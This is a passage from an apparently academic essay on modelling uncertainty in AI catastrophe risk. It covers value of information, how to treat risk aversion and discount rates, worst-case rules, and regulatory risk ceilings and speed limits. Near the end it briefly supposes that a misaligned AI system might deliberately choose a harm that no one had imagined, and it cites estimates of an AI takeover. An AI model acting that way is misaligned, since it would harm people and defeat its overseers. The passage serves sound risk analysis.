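Critics objected to the multiplication itself, because a catastrophe might happen by many routes. One reader multiplied six random numbers between 10 and 90 percent, which gives about 1.5 percent on average without using any information about AI. Bates replied that critics who believe in several routes should publish a model of them, since the search for models had found only Carlsmith's. This is a fair defence of choosing Carlsmith's model, but it does not make the result a good estimate of the total risk.

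The essay won a third prize of $25,000 in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft did not specifically criticise the essay. He wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* puts Carlsmith's argument into Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams. It uses estimates of the risk from the researchers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's report, and the median estimate is 9.15 percent. A distribution fitted to these estimates gives about a 10 percent chance that the risk is above 17 percent, and about a 5 percent chance that it is above 27 percent. The paper argues that it "misses the point" to conclude that the median outcome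 is human survival, and that these high values deserve the most attention.

The reviewers estimated the risk by 2070 and included the chance that nobody builds such systems. Both should make their figures lower than Bates's, yet their median is at least three times as high. The choice of respondents and the treatment of their answers evidently matter more here than the difference between the questions.

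### The value of finding out

Bates has a better argument for paying attention to the low-risk majority. A homeowner might think their house has a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year, then learn from a builder that the chance is 50 percent if a particular electrician wired it and 1 percent otherwise. The owner should replace the wiring in the first case and do almost nothing in the second, so it is worth finding out who did the work. Bates recommends preparing separate strategies for a high-risk and a low-risk world, and spending much more on learning which one we live in.

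The value of information is the expected welfare when society can choose the best policy for each value of p, minus the highest expected welfare it can get without knowing p. In the example at the start of this section, a society that knew p would race when p is 2 percent, for a welfare of 1.078, and pause when p is 60 percent, for a welfare of 1. Its expected welfare would be 0.8 × 1.078 + 0.2 × 1, or about 1.062. Without knowing p, its best choice is to pause, for a welfare of 1, so the value of information is about 0.062.

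That is the most any study of p could be worth, before subtracting its cost and any loss from waiting. A study with a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing p would be worth a thousandth as much. If welfare under pausing is valued at $10 million a person, that study would still be worth about $620 a person.

Most studies give imperfect answers. Suppose a test identifies the true value of p 90 percent of the time, whichever value it is. If society races after a reassuring result and pauses after an alarming one, the test is worth 0.045, or 72 percent of the value of perfect information. At 70 percent accuracy, it is worth only 0.010. Below about 64 percent, it is worth nothing, because society should pause even after a reassuring result.

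More research may not be worth its cost when the decision is already clear. In *Cost-effectiveness of linezolid to ventilator-associated pneumonia in Colombia*, one antibiotic has a 99 percent chance of being the most cost-effective. Perfect information would be worth $2.22 per patient, or about $22,000 in total for 1,000 patients a year over ten years.

The value of information also depends on whether the uncertainty is about something people can discover. One reader of Bates's essay imagined two respondents who both put the chance of survival at 50 percent. The first thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 99 percent chance of survival, or hard, with a 1 percent chance. Research now could help only if the second respondent is right, but the survey records the same answer for both. The spread of Bates's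 draws comes from disagreement between respondents, so it does not show how much of the uncertainty research could resolve.

### The value of learning one input

The value of information about a single input is the average gain in welfare from learning that input's value before choosing a policy. To calculate it, the analyst supposes that society learns the value and then chooses the policy with the highest expected welfare, averaging over the inputs that remain unknown.

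This can rank inputs differently from the variance decomposition. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, and p has a 90 percent chance of being 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of being 60 percent. Racing is better at the outset, with an average D of 0.43.

| Input learned | Share of the variance of D due to it alone | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from racing, b | 63% | 0 |
| Chance of catastrophe, p | 34% | 0.036 |

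Learning b would change the expected gain a great deal, but even at b = 0.2, racing beats pausing by 0.074 on average. Society would race whatever it learned about b, so that knowledge has no value for this decision. Learning that p is 60 percent would make pausing better than racing by 0.36. There is a 10 percent chance of learning this, so the expected value of learning p is 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036.

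The values of learning each input separately also do not add up to the value of learning both. In the earlier variance decomposition, b was uniform between 0 and 0.5 and p was uniform between 0 and 20 percent. With those distributions, learning b alone is worth 0.011 and learning p alone is worth nothing, but learning both is worth 0.016, because knowing p becomes useful once society knows that b is small.

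Bates looks for the most informative step by comparing the answers in draws with a risk below 3 percent to those in draws with a risk above 35 percent. The results suggest that containment is the most useful step to study, apart from the deliberate misuse of AI, but Bates concludes that the difficulty of alignment is the best early sign. Neither finding is strictly a value of information, because the model contains no policies. A step could separate safe worlds from dangerous ones perfectly and still not be worth studying if society would do the same thing in both.

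### Why report the share at all

The share of draws shows how often people would regret a policy. In the opening example, if the truth later comes out, a government that pauses has an 80 percent chance of learning that racing would have been better. A policy that usually looks mistaken in hindsight may be hard to sustain, so its supporters need to prepare the public for that. But the amount of regret matters more than its frequency. Pausing has an expected regret of 0.062, which equals the value of information because perfect knowledge would remove that loss. Racing is wrong in only one draw in five, but its expected regret is higher, at 0.112.

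The share is also less sensitive than the mean to extreme values that nobody can estimate well. Raising the higher value of p from 60 to 90 percent changes average D from −0.05 to −0.12, but racing is still better in 80 percent of draws. If a policy is better in nearly every draw, few of the parameter combinations considered would change the advice. In the opening example, this stability is a weakness, because the share leaves out the size of the loss that makes racing the worse choice.

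When decision-makers disagree, the share shows how much support a policy is likely to have. If four legislators in five are sure that p is 2 percent and the fifth is sure that it is 60 percent, a majority will vote to race. The mean shows what a legislator who gives all five opinions equal weight should prefer. People with different values of b can also each find their own position on an acceptability curve without first agreeing on a value.

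An analyst can serve all these readers by reporting the share of draws a policy wins along with its average margin when it wins and when it loses. In the opening example, racing wins 80 percent of draws by 0.078 and loses the other 20 percent by 0.56. Those four numbers are enough to calculate the mean, the expected regret of each policy and the value of learning p.

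## Whether value judgements should be drawn from distributions

People who agree on every fact about AI may still disagree about whether to race, because they value the outcomes differently. The models represent these differences with normative parameters, mainly the discount rate, the weight on future generations and, in part, risk aversion (γ). An analyst could draw these parameters from distributions, as with the chance of catastrophe, or fix them and show the results for several values, as Jones does with altruism towards future generations.

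### The case for fixing them

Suppose two ministers agree that racing carries a 15 percent risk of extinction and would raise growth to 10 percent a year. One thinks γ should be 1 and the other thinks it should be 2. In Jones's richer model, the first would accept a risk of up to 36 percent and the second only 4.9 percent. If an analyst treats the two values as equally likely and sets welfare under pausing to 1, racing has an average net value of 0.115. This positive average would seem to favour racing, but it hides the disagreement between the first minister, who should favour racing, and the second, who should oppose it.

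Averaging over γ also makes the disagreement about it look like something research could settle. By the method of the last section, learning the true γ would be worth 0.053, or about 5 percent of all welfare under pausing. But if γ expresses a value judgement, no experiment could provide that information.

The usual advice, given by Morgan and Henrion (1990) in *The Nature and Sources of Uncertainty*, is to vary value judgements openly instead of giving them probabilities. Health economists usually do this with the discount rate. They draw treatment effects and costs from distributions, but fix the discount rate and then repeat the analysis at another rate. Similarly, Sunstein and Rowell cite US federal guidance from 2003 that suggests using discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent.

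*Methodologies of Uncertainty* argues that some economists wrongly treat the dispute over discounting as one that evidence or better technique could resolve. It suggests looking instead for the policies on which the two sides would differ. A single averaged ranking may also persuade few people. *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* notes that people with other ethical frameworks may not find cost-benefit rankings of climate policies compelling.

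### The case for drawing them

Morgan and Henrion also accept that people can be uncertain about what they like. A minister who finds the arguments for γ = 1 and γ = 2 about equally convincing is in a different position from two ministers who have each made up their minds. She still has to choose a policy, and her confidence in each value seems relevant to that choice.

Philosophers call uncertainty about which moral theory is right moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, proposes maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option. If someone has 70 percent confidence in a theory on which a policy gains 1 and 30 percent in a theory on which it loses 5, the policy's expected choiceworthiness is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8. Under this approach, they should reject the policy even though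 they think the theory that favours it is more likely to be right.

Another argument for drawing γ from a distribution is that it partly describes behaviour. Kaplow and Weisbach (2011), in *Discount rates, social judgments, individuals' risk preferences, and uncertainty*, object that much of the literature uses one parameter both for how people choose when outcomes are uncertain, which is an empirical question, and for how society should weigh one person's welfare against another's, which is an ethical one. An analyst who separates them could draw the first from estimates of behaviour and vary the second openly.

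The separation is harder for extinction, because the estimates come from private choices. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that individuals may accept a risk of their own death more readily than humanity should accept a risk of extinction, since reproduction lets the species survive individual deaths. The decision to deploy AI may also fall to a few leaders with unusually low risk aversion. An analyst therefore has to make a value judgement about whose γ to describe before choosing a distribution for it. *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates* makes the same objection to economists who claim only to describe society's views on discounting, because the usual method counts only the views of people alive today.

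Surveys of experts provide ready-made distributions. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp and colleagues (2018) asked about 200 experts for the rate at which future welfare should count for less purely because it comes later. The median answer was 0.5 percent a year, the mean was 1.1 percent and the most common answer was zero. Welfare a century from now would keep 61 percent of its weight at the median rate, 33 percent at the mean and all of it at zero.

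*Harnessing the uncertainty monster* combines several sources of uncertainty and ambiguity into a single discount rate that falls close to zero by the end of the century. The method resembles Weitzman's averaging of discount factors, which makes sense when the unknown is a future interest rate but has an odd consequence when people disagree about values. If one person gives future welfare its full weight and another discounts it by 4 percent a year, the average of their discount factors implies a rate of 2 percent at first but less than 0.1 percent after a century. The more patient person's view then almost entirely determines the value placed on the distant future, although neither person has changed their mind.

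### Utilities without a common scale

Drawing γ also creates a technical problem. Averaging welfare over different values of γ requires a common unit, which expected utility theory does not provide. As the economist Sherwin Rosen explains in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (1988), we can multiply a utility function by any positive number, or add any constant to it, without changing the choices it implies, as long as we do the same for every state, including death. If we set the utility of death to zero, we can no longer add a constant, but we can still multiply by any positive number.

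With a single γ, multiplying welfare by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is better. But if an analyst averages welfare across γ = 1 and γ = 2, multiplying it by a thousand only at γ = 2 may change which policy has the higher average, even though the better policy at each value stays the same.

The formulas for Jones's richer model provide an example. Suppose the risk of extinction is 30 percent, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, and γ is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The first three rows of the table measure consumption in multiples of today's level, and the last row measures it in dollars, with today's consumption at $56,000.

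| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare under pausing | 350 | 325 | 337.5 |
| Expected welfare under racing | 385 | 239 | 312 |
| Net value of racing | 35 | −86 | −25 |
| Net value of racing, consumption in dollars | 35 | −0.0015 | 17.5 |

On average, pausing is better in the first unit and racing is better in the second. Under logarithmic utility, a change of unit only adds a constant, which disappears once the utility of death is set to zero. At γ = 2, utility depends on 1 divided by consumption, so writing consumption as 56,000 instead of 1 makes every welfare figure 56,000 times smaller, and the draws with γ = 2 have almost no influence on the average.

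The largest acceptable risk is 36 percent if consumption is measured in dollars, 24 percent if it is measured in multiples of today's consumption, and 9 percent if the unit is ten times today's consumption. By changing only the unit, an analyst could get any cut-off between 4.9 percent, the cut-off for γ = 2 alone, and 36 percent, the cut-off for γ = 1 alone.

An analyst could easily make this choice by accident. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a year of present life has a utility of about 10.8 at γ = 1 and about 1 at γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner do not combine results across values of γ, so this difference in scale does not affect their findings. But averaging their welfare formula over these two values, at a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent, would give a largest acceptable risk of 43 percent. Rescaling utility so that pausing is worth 1 at both values would lower it to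 29 percent.

Some values of γ would dominate the average on any scale. At γ = 0.7, with the same growth and discount rates, welfare under successful AI is infinite. If an analyst gives γ = 0.7 even a 1 percent probability, average welfare from racing is also infinite, and racing is the better policy at any risk short of certain extinction.

MacAskill and his co-authors offer one proposal for theories with no common scale, which is to rescale them so that each theory's values have the same variance across the available options. With only two options, this makes the gap between them equally large under every theory, so the policy with more than half of the total confidence behind it always wins. For the choice between racing and pausing, the method would therefore ignore how much is at stake under each theory. Counting the draws that favour a policy has the same weakness.

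### Converting welfare into risk or money

Expressing each result as a quantity that means the same thing at every γ avoids part of the problem. The largest acceptable risk is one such quantity, because it depends only on the ratio of welfare with and without AI. In the example, the cut-offs of 36 and 4.9 percent average to 20.6 percent whether consumption is measured in dollars or in multiples of today's level.

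Instead of averaging the cut-offs, we could use ratios by setting welfare under pausing to 1 at each γ, as in the running model, and averaging the net value of racing. The largest acceptable risk is then 23.7 percent. At a risk of 22 percent, pausing is better if we average the cut-offs, but racing is better if we average the net values. Using ratios greatly narrows the range of possible answers, but an analyst still has to choose among those that remain.

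Money works well as a common unit for small changes. In Jones's spending model, the value of life is already measured in years of consumption, so the return on the first dollar of safety spending is the same at every γ. For large changes, the result depends on whether the analyst measures what a society would give up to get its preferred option or what it would demand to accept the other. At a risk of 30 percent, a society with γ = 1 would give up 63 percent of its consumption after a successful transition to keep the option of racing, while one with γ = 2 would give up 77 percent of its consumption under a pause to avoid racing. Averaging these amounts favours pausing. But the society with γ = 1 would demand 101 percent more consumption to agree to a pause, and the average favours racing if the analyst uses that figure instead of the 63 percent.

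### One simulation for each set of values

As a middle course, the analyst can fix the normative parameters at one set of values, run the whole simulation over the uncertain facts, and repeat this for each of the other sets. The analyst then reports the results side by side without averaging them.

Morgan (2006), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, gives similar advice about experts who disagree on facts. He argues that it is often best to work out what each expert's view implies, so that decision-makers can see whether the differences matter. In a study of sulphur pollution from a coal-fired power plant, he and his colleagues obtained estimates from nine atmospheric scientists and from health experts, and ran the analysis for each pairing of scientist and health expert. Much of the debate had been about the atmospheric science, but uncertainty about the health damage mattered far more.

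We can do the same with Jones's richer model. Suppose we are unsure both how dangerous AI is and whether it will halve mortality, and treat the two as independent. Expected welfare then depends on the risk only through its average, so we can calculate the largest acceptable average risk without sampling.

| Risk aversion | AI will not halve mortality | Even chance that it will | AI will certainly halve it |
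|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 36% | 50% | 59% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 19% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 16% | 26.5% |

If the average risk is 10 percent and there is an even chance of longer lives, racing is the better policy under all three values of γ, so people can agree on the policy without agreeing on γ. But if medical research ruled out the longer lives, people with γ = 2 or 3 should switch to pausing, while those with γ = 1 should still favour racing. Averaging over γ would hide both the agreement and how easily a medical finding could end it.

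The amount to spend on safety is much less sensitive to γ, so people who disagree about whether to race could still agree on roughly how much to spend. In Jones's model with consistent units, a 5 percent risk and the other inputs at baseline, the best budget is 9.4 percent of GDP at γ = 1, 8.3 percent at γ = 2 and 7.5 percent at γ = 3.

Side-by-side reporting becomes less clear as the number of normative parameters grows. The four values of γ and four discount rates in *The Economics of p(doom)* make 16 combinations, and adding three weights on future generations would make 48. Few readers would study 48 distributions, and some would pick the one that supports the policy they already prefer. An analyst who shows only three or four has to decide which views are worth including, and readers may assume that those views are equally reasonable.

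The labels can also be ambiguous. Growiec and Prettner explain that their discount rate can incorporate population growth. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, a planner who discounts average welfare by 3 percent would make the same choice as one who discounts total welfare by 4 percent, so a rate of 3 percent can describe either ethical view.

Keeping the values separate still leaves value judgements in the rest of the simulation. *Methodologies of Uncertainty* argues that the ethical reasons for choosing a discount rate also bear on the choice of probability distributions. Someone who thinks society should take particular care to avoid disaster may have the same reason to prefer a low discount rate and to give the worst outcomes more weight. I still think separate simulations are the best default because they let readers see how much of the advice depends on values, but they cannot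 determine which set of values a government should use.

### Longtermist weights in government decisions

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even if longtermists are right about the importance of future generations. They consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people within ten years by at least 0.1 percentage points.

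Using the government's lowest value of a statistical life, $7 million, Shulman and Thornley find that the package would save American lives worth $646 billion at a discount rate of 7 percent, or about $945 billion at 3 percent. The benefits exceed the costs at both official rates, and the result would reverse only at rates above 12 percent. The estimated effect on risk matters more than the discount rate. At 7 percent, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points, and they argue only briefly that it would lower the risk by more than this.

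Shulman and Thornley contrast this approach with a "strong longtermist policy", which assumes it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Such a policy could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Governments might raise consumption taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. They argue that voters would vote out a government that did this, and that longtermists also have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

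Drawing the weight on future generations from a distribution would not avoid this problem. Suppose an analyst gives 99 percent probability to the view that extinction is only as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, and 1 percent to the view that it is a million times worse. The average weight is about 10,000, so the less likely view determines almost the whole result.

Shulman and Thornley instead propose counting what citizens would pay to protect future generations. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually on projects such as refuges, where survivors of a catastrophe could shelter and later rebuild civilisation. The weight on future generations then becomes an empirical quantity, present citizens' willingness to pay, which an analyst could estimate from surveys and draw from a distribution.

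The answers may depend on how the survey frames the question. Shulman and Thornley cite a study in which 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The method also counts future people's interests only as far as people alive today care about them.

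Shulman and Thornley expect governments to lose little by leaving out longtermist weights, because the measures that do most to prevent extinction already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and further measures achieve less once those are in place. In one of their illustrations, a programme for safer biological research halves the chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a monitoring network halves the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. Either measure alone lowers a 1 percent risk by half a percentage point, but adding the research programme after the network lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

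This argument is more convincing for safety budgets than for the choice between racing and pausing. A long pause could delay cures and other benefits for people alive today, and Shulman and Thornley themselves list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens of a strong longtermist policy. If removing most of the danger required a long pause, leaving out longtermist weights could change the decision.

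## When the input distributions themselves are in doubt

There are no past AI transitions to count, so a distribution for the chance of catastrophe records what the analyst already believed, and a simulation may only restate that belief in a more elaborate form. Even the ranking of inputs by their share of the variance changes with the weights the analyst chooses.

### Estimates from 5 to 75 percent

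Figures in current use differ by a factor of fifteen. The highest is 75 percent, which Gan adopts from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. It covers the 18 months that, in the worked example, full-speed development takes to get from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The lowest figures are the survey medians of 5 to 10 percent.

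Part of this spread arises because the estimates answer different questions. The 75 percent figure is conditional on full-speed development, whereas Samotsvety's covers whatever course the world takes. Someone who gives full-speed development a one in three chance and thinks any slower course is safe could accept both.

None of the figures was meant to be relied on heavily. The AI Futures Project describes itself as highly uncertain and gives its numbers "for the sake of example", but other models have since used them as inputs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of treaties to pause AI, uses 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25 percent. Lashkari's slides list several biases that could distort the surveys, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. They also quote Dietterich, a former president of the AI research association AAAI,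 complaining that many of the questions take the existential-risk perspective for granted.

In the running model, a 5 percent risk requires a prize b of at least 0.053 to justify racing, and a 75 percent risk requires a prize of at least 3. Anyone whose b lies outside that range can ignore the dispute, because all the estimates lead to the same decision. Three of the five values of b that Jones's cut-offs imply lie inside the range.

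### Defending only the mean

Under expected-utility theory, only the mean of a one-time probability affects the choice, so the analyst doesn't have to defend the shape of the distribution or its tails. The analyst only has to defend the claim that the mean is above or below the switching value, which is one third when b is 0.5.

This narrows the dispute but doesn't end it, because no data show how best to weight the possible values of p. Suppose an analyst takes those values to be 75, 25 and 7.5 percent. Equal weights give a mean of 36 percent, which favours pausing. Weights of 10, 30 and 60 percent give a mean of 19.5 percent, which favours racing.

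The reply also fails if p is a hazard rate that lasts for many years, because the chance of survival is then convex in p. It fails too if society can learn before it chooses, because the value of learning depends on the whole distribution, not only its mean.

### Planning for the worst plausible probability

Some people reject the premise that an unknown probability should count the same as a known one. Many would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture, even if they have no reason to think that red is rarer in the second. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Lashkari suggests a version of Jones's problem that allows for it:

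max over a, min over π in Π, of π(a)u_EC(a) + (1 − π(a))u_N(a).

Here a is the policy, π(a) is the chance of catastrophe under that policy, and Π is the set of plausible probabilities. u_EC and u_N are utility with and without a catastrophe. For each policy, the planner finds the plausible probability that gives the worst result, then picks the policy whose worst result is best. Lashkari poses this as a question about Jones's framework but does not answer it.

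In the running model, pausing is always worth 1, and racing is worth least at the highest plausible p. The planner should therefore race only if that p is below the switching value, and the rest of the set doesn't affect the decision. The table uses b = 0.5.

| Plausible range of p | Net value of racing at the worst p | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10% | 0.35 | Race |
| 5 to 25% | 0.125 | Race |
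| 5 to 75% | −0.625 | Pause |

Under the worst-case rule, adding one forecaster to the set can reverse the advice. If an analyst believes that p is 7.5 percent, racing has a net value of 0.388. Giving the 75 percent estimate a 1 percent weight lowers that value to 0.377 under expected welfare, but including the estimate at all lowers it to −0.625 under the worst-case rule. The analyst no longer has to choose weights, but the advice now depends on whom the analyst includes, and there is no more evidence for that choice than for the weights.

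A planner could compromise by giving some weight to the worst case and the rest to the mean. With a mean of 10 percent and an upper edge of 75 percent, pausing becomes better once the worst case gets more than 36 percent of the weight. But that weight is another number that no data supports.

Worst-case reasoning doesn't always favour caution either. Suppose p could be as high as 40 percent, but pausing would leave society exposed to pandemics that AI would prevent, with up to a 20 percent chance of extinction. In the worst case, racing is then worth 0.9 and pausing 0.8, so the planner should race, whereas a model that left out the pandemics would favour pausing.

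The same problem is sharper in Jones's spending model. With consistent units and the other inputs at baseline, a planner who guards against the highest plausible risk should spend nothing if that risk is 2 percent, 8.3 percent of GDP if it is 5 percent, and 15.8 percent if it is 10 percent. But Jones's range for the share of the risk that spending could remove also includes zero. If the planner guards against that possibility too, the best budget is zero whatever the level of risk, because in the worst case spending removes none of it.

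### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a regulator that has no distribution for the productivity of safety research. The regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly hazard of catastrophe never exceeds a ceiling and that no milestone in AI capability arrives more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Both guarantees must hold at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out, so it needs a lower bound on productivity. Gan asks how high that bound must be.

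A lab in the model divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Some of the hazard comes from operating the current AI system, and some from each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge S that multiplies both hazards by e^(−S), so each increase of 0.69 in S halves them.

Gan fits the model to two judgements from the AI Futures Project, a 75 percent risk at full speed and a 40 percent risk under strict regulation. At the fitted productivity, a = 1, a month of safety research using the usual 5 percent of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At a = 0.5, research produces knowledge half as fast.

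The minimum learning time follows in four steps.

1. Without safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. The lab therefore needs S to reach at least ln(2.82/0.0492) = 4.05, or nearly six halvings.
2. Giving safety research all the computing power multiplies its usual share by 20, but diminishing returns make learning only 2.74 times as fast. Knowledge can therefore grow by at most 0.236a a month.
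3. Dividing the first number by the second gives a minimum of 17.2/a months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more. Since 17.2/a cannot exceed 30, a must be at least 0.57.

Every schedule must satisfy this bound. At half the fitted productivity, the lab would need 34 months. If the regulator cannot rule out productivities close to zero, it cannot guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard.

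Meeting the bound may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan therefore constructs a policy that succeeds at a slightly higher productivity. The lab does only safety research for the first 12 months. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it can then follow the original 18-month development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest goes to safety research, which proceeds at 2.59 times the usual speed.

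At full pace, the last step to the final model is as dangerous as operating it, so this policy must halve the hazard once more, which brings the knowledge it needs to 4.74 units. At the fitted productivity, it would produce 0.0861 × (12 × 2.74 + 18 × 2.59) = 6.85 units. It therefore keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 (4.74/6.85) of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, we cannot tell from Gan's results whether any policy keeps both.

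Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. If the regulator has enough evidence to rule out everything below the fitted productivity, the lab can learn for only 7.5 months and then serve customers without interruption. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of five-year value, though they still lose about half of the value over two years. This shorter policy also leaves an 8 percent risk at the fitted productivity, compared with 2 percent for the 30-month policy.

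### What the guarantee still assumes

The productivity bounds are fractions of a fitted value that comes from the AI Futures Project's example. They also depend on the assumption that lessons from early models keep protecting later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, learning first and then developing works only when productivity is at least 1.07 times the fitted value. If safety research also becomes three times as productive with stronger models, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. But the hazard can exceed the ceiling before a late pause begins, so the regulator has to check the hazard along the whole path.

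Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. Neither bound changes, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, so the result doesn't show that the dispute over the danger is irrelevant. The last column below shows the results of Gan's formula with the ceiling held at 0.0492.

| Risk at full speed | Gan's ceiling, per month | Necessary bound with Gan's ceiling | Necessary bound with ceiling fixed at 0.0492 |
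|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

People who disagree about the danger can therefore agree on the required productivity only if they accept ceilings that differ 27-fold. If the law fixes the ceiling, the required productivity again depends on the disputed estimate of the danger.

Enforcing the ceiling would also depend on opinion, because under the AI Futures Project's proposal the regulator would judge each company's hazard by a weighted average of outside assessors' estimates. The ceiling alone would give little protection. A lab whose hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The 8 percent figure comes from a simulated path that stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

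A regulator could instead fix how the lab divides its computing power. The dates are then certain, but the risk varies with productivity, and the fixed split can increase it. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab spends longer operating each dangerous model. A planner who considered only the worst case for racing would miss this worst case for slowing down.

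### A speed limit for firms that know more

The regulator may also be unsure what AI companies know and want. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm that can learn about a technology both by expanding its use, which it cannot reverse, and by waiting. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and gives less weight to harms, or more to gains, than society does.

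The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology that changes with the regulator's information. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm may expand the technology more slowly than this, but not faster.

If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator cannot do better than the speed limit, so no policy can guarantee more. If the firm does know more, it may choose to go slower. The firm is keener on the technology than society is, so news bad enough to hold the firm back also gives society a reason to want restraint. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well in every such case. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is also the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would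 never have reason to abandon later. The results still hold if waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

The guarantee does not cover the regulator's own beliefs. The regulator sets the speed limit by maximising expected welfare, which requires a probability that the technology is harmful. Two regulators who started with probabilities of 5 and 75 percent could set very different limits, each with a valid guarantee. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, recommends a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota. It acknowledges some tension in averaging over what the regulator will learn while preparing for the worst about what the firm learns.

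### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Computing an average or a worst case requires a list of possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that no such list exists for advanced AI. A regulator who worries that a new drug may damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and only has to estimate how often it will happen. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms. Many harms from AI have not happened yet and no one has thought of them, so an analyst cannot assign probabilities to them. People also tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

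They propose to extend the list by repeating a procedure.

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, what happens and where someone could have stopped it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the story is and how much damage it would do.
3. The agency combines these estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result and writes another story.

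The template is an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack has happened.

Suppose the underwriters give a scenario a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a loss of $500 billion, for an expected loss of $500 million a year. An analyst with only a 20 percent chance of thinking of the scenario unaided would underestimate the risk by $400 million a year on average. Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to prevent overestimates, since sceptical underwriters can give a vivid story a very low probability.

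Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the underwriters' estimates cannot be checked against reality unless the catastrophe happens. The scenario writers may also keep producing variations on familiar disasters, and a misaligned AI system might deliberately choose a harm that people had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for that reason, although secrecy would make it harder to pool knowledge.

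The objection is weaker when the catastrophe is extinction, because extinction is a single well-defined outcome whatever causes it, and an analyst can judge p directly without listing every route. But if the analyst instead adds up the probabilities of separate routes, the total is only a lower limit on p. With b = 0.1, the switching value is 9.1 percent. If the listed routes add up to 6 percent, racing is better unless the unlisted ones add more than about 3 percentage points, and the analyst can never find out how much is still missing by writing more scenarios.

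The running model omits other outcomes entirely. Lashkari asks about catastrophes that leave people alive, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. There may also be benefits that nobody has imagined, and *Dark Speculation* lists only harms. An analyst who kept adding new dangers to p but never added new benefits to b would move steadily towards pausing. A worst-case planner would favour a pause after a single story about the end of the world. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators against this response, and say that any such exercise should also consider how people would try to prevent the disaster.

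## How climate economics has propagated uncertainty

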